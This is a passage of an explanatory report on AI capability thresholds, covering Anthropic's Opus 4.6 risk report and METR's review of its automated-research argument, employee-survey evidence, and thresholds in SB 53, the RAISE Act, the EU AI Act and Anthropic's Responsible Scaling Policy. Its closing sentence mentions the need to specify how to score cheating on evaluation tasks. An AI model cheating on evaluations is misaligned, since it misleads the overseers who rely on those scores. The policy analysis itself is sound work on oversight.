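Anthropic has also used one risk as a proxy for others. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, and treated AI research as an "early proxy" for research in other dangerous fields. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted that the proxy was probably valid but called for an explicit argument. Such an argument could compare models with human experts in several fields to check that models become dangerous in AI research first.

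The evidence about AI research was thin. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The lowest risk they could choose was a chance below 50% that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so the survey couldn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence such as its own evaluations and the absence of credible reports that the public model was automating research. Time horizons contributed to METR's general impression of the model and were one of several pieces of evidence supporting the decision to clear it.

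### Thresholds in law and safety frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks usually define danger separately for each domain, by what a model could do or help someone do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that helps people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A general score can inform a judgment about whether a model has reached such a threshold but can't replace that judgment.

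Laws use general measures, such as training compute, mainly to decide whom they cover. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

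No law or company framework appears to set a threshold as a time horizon. The nearest equivalent was a checkpoint in Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic used task length for screening. Reaching the checkpoint led to more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, but it didn't automatically trigger stricter safeguards.

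A company could still write a horizon threshold into its own framework. Under SB 53, large developers must publish their frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of them. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A threshold in hours would be easier to enforce than one that depends on the word "severe", but only if the framework also specified the task suite, the token budget and how to score cheating.
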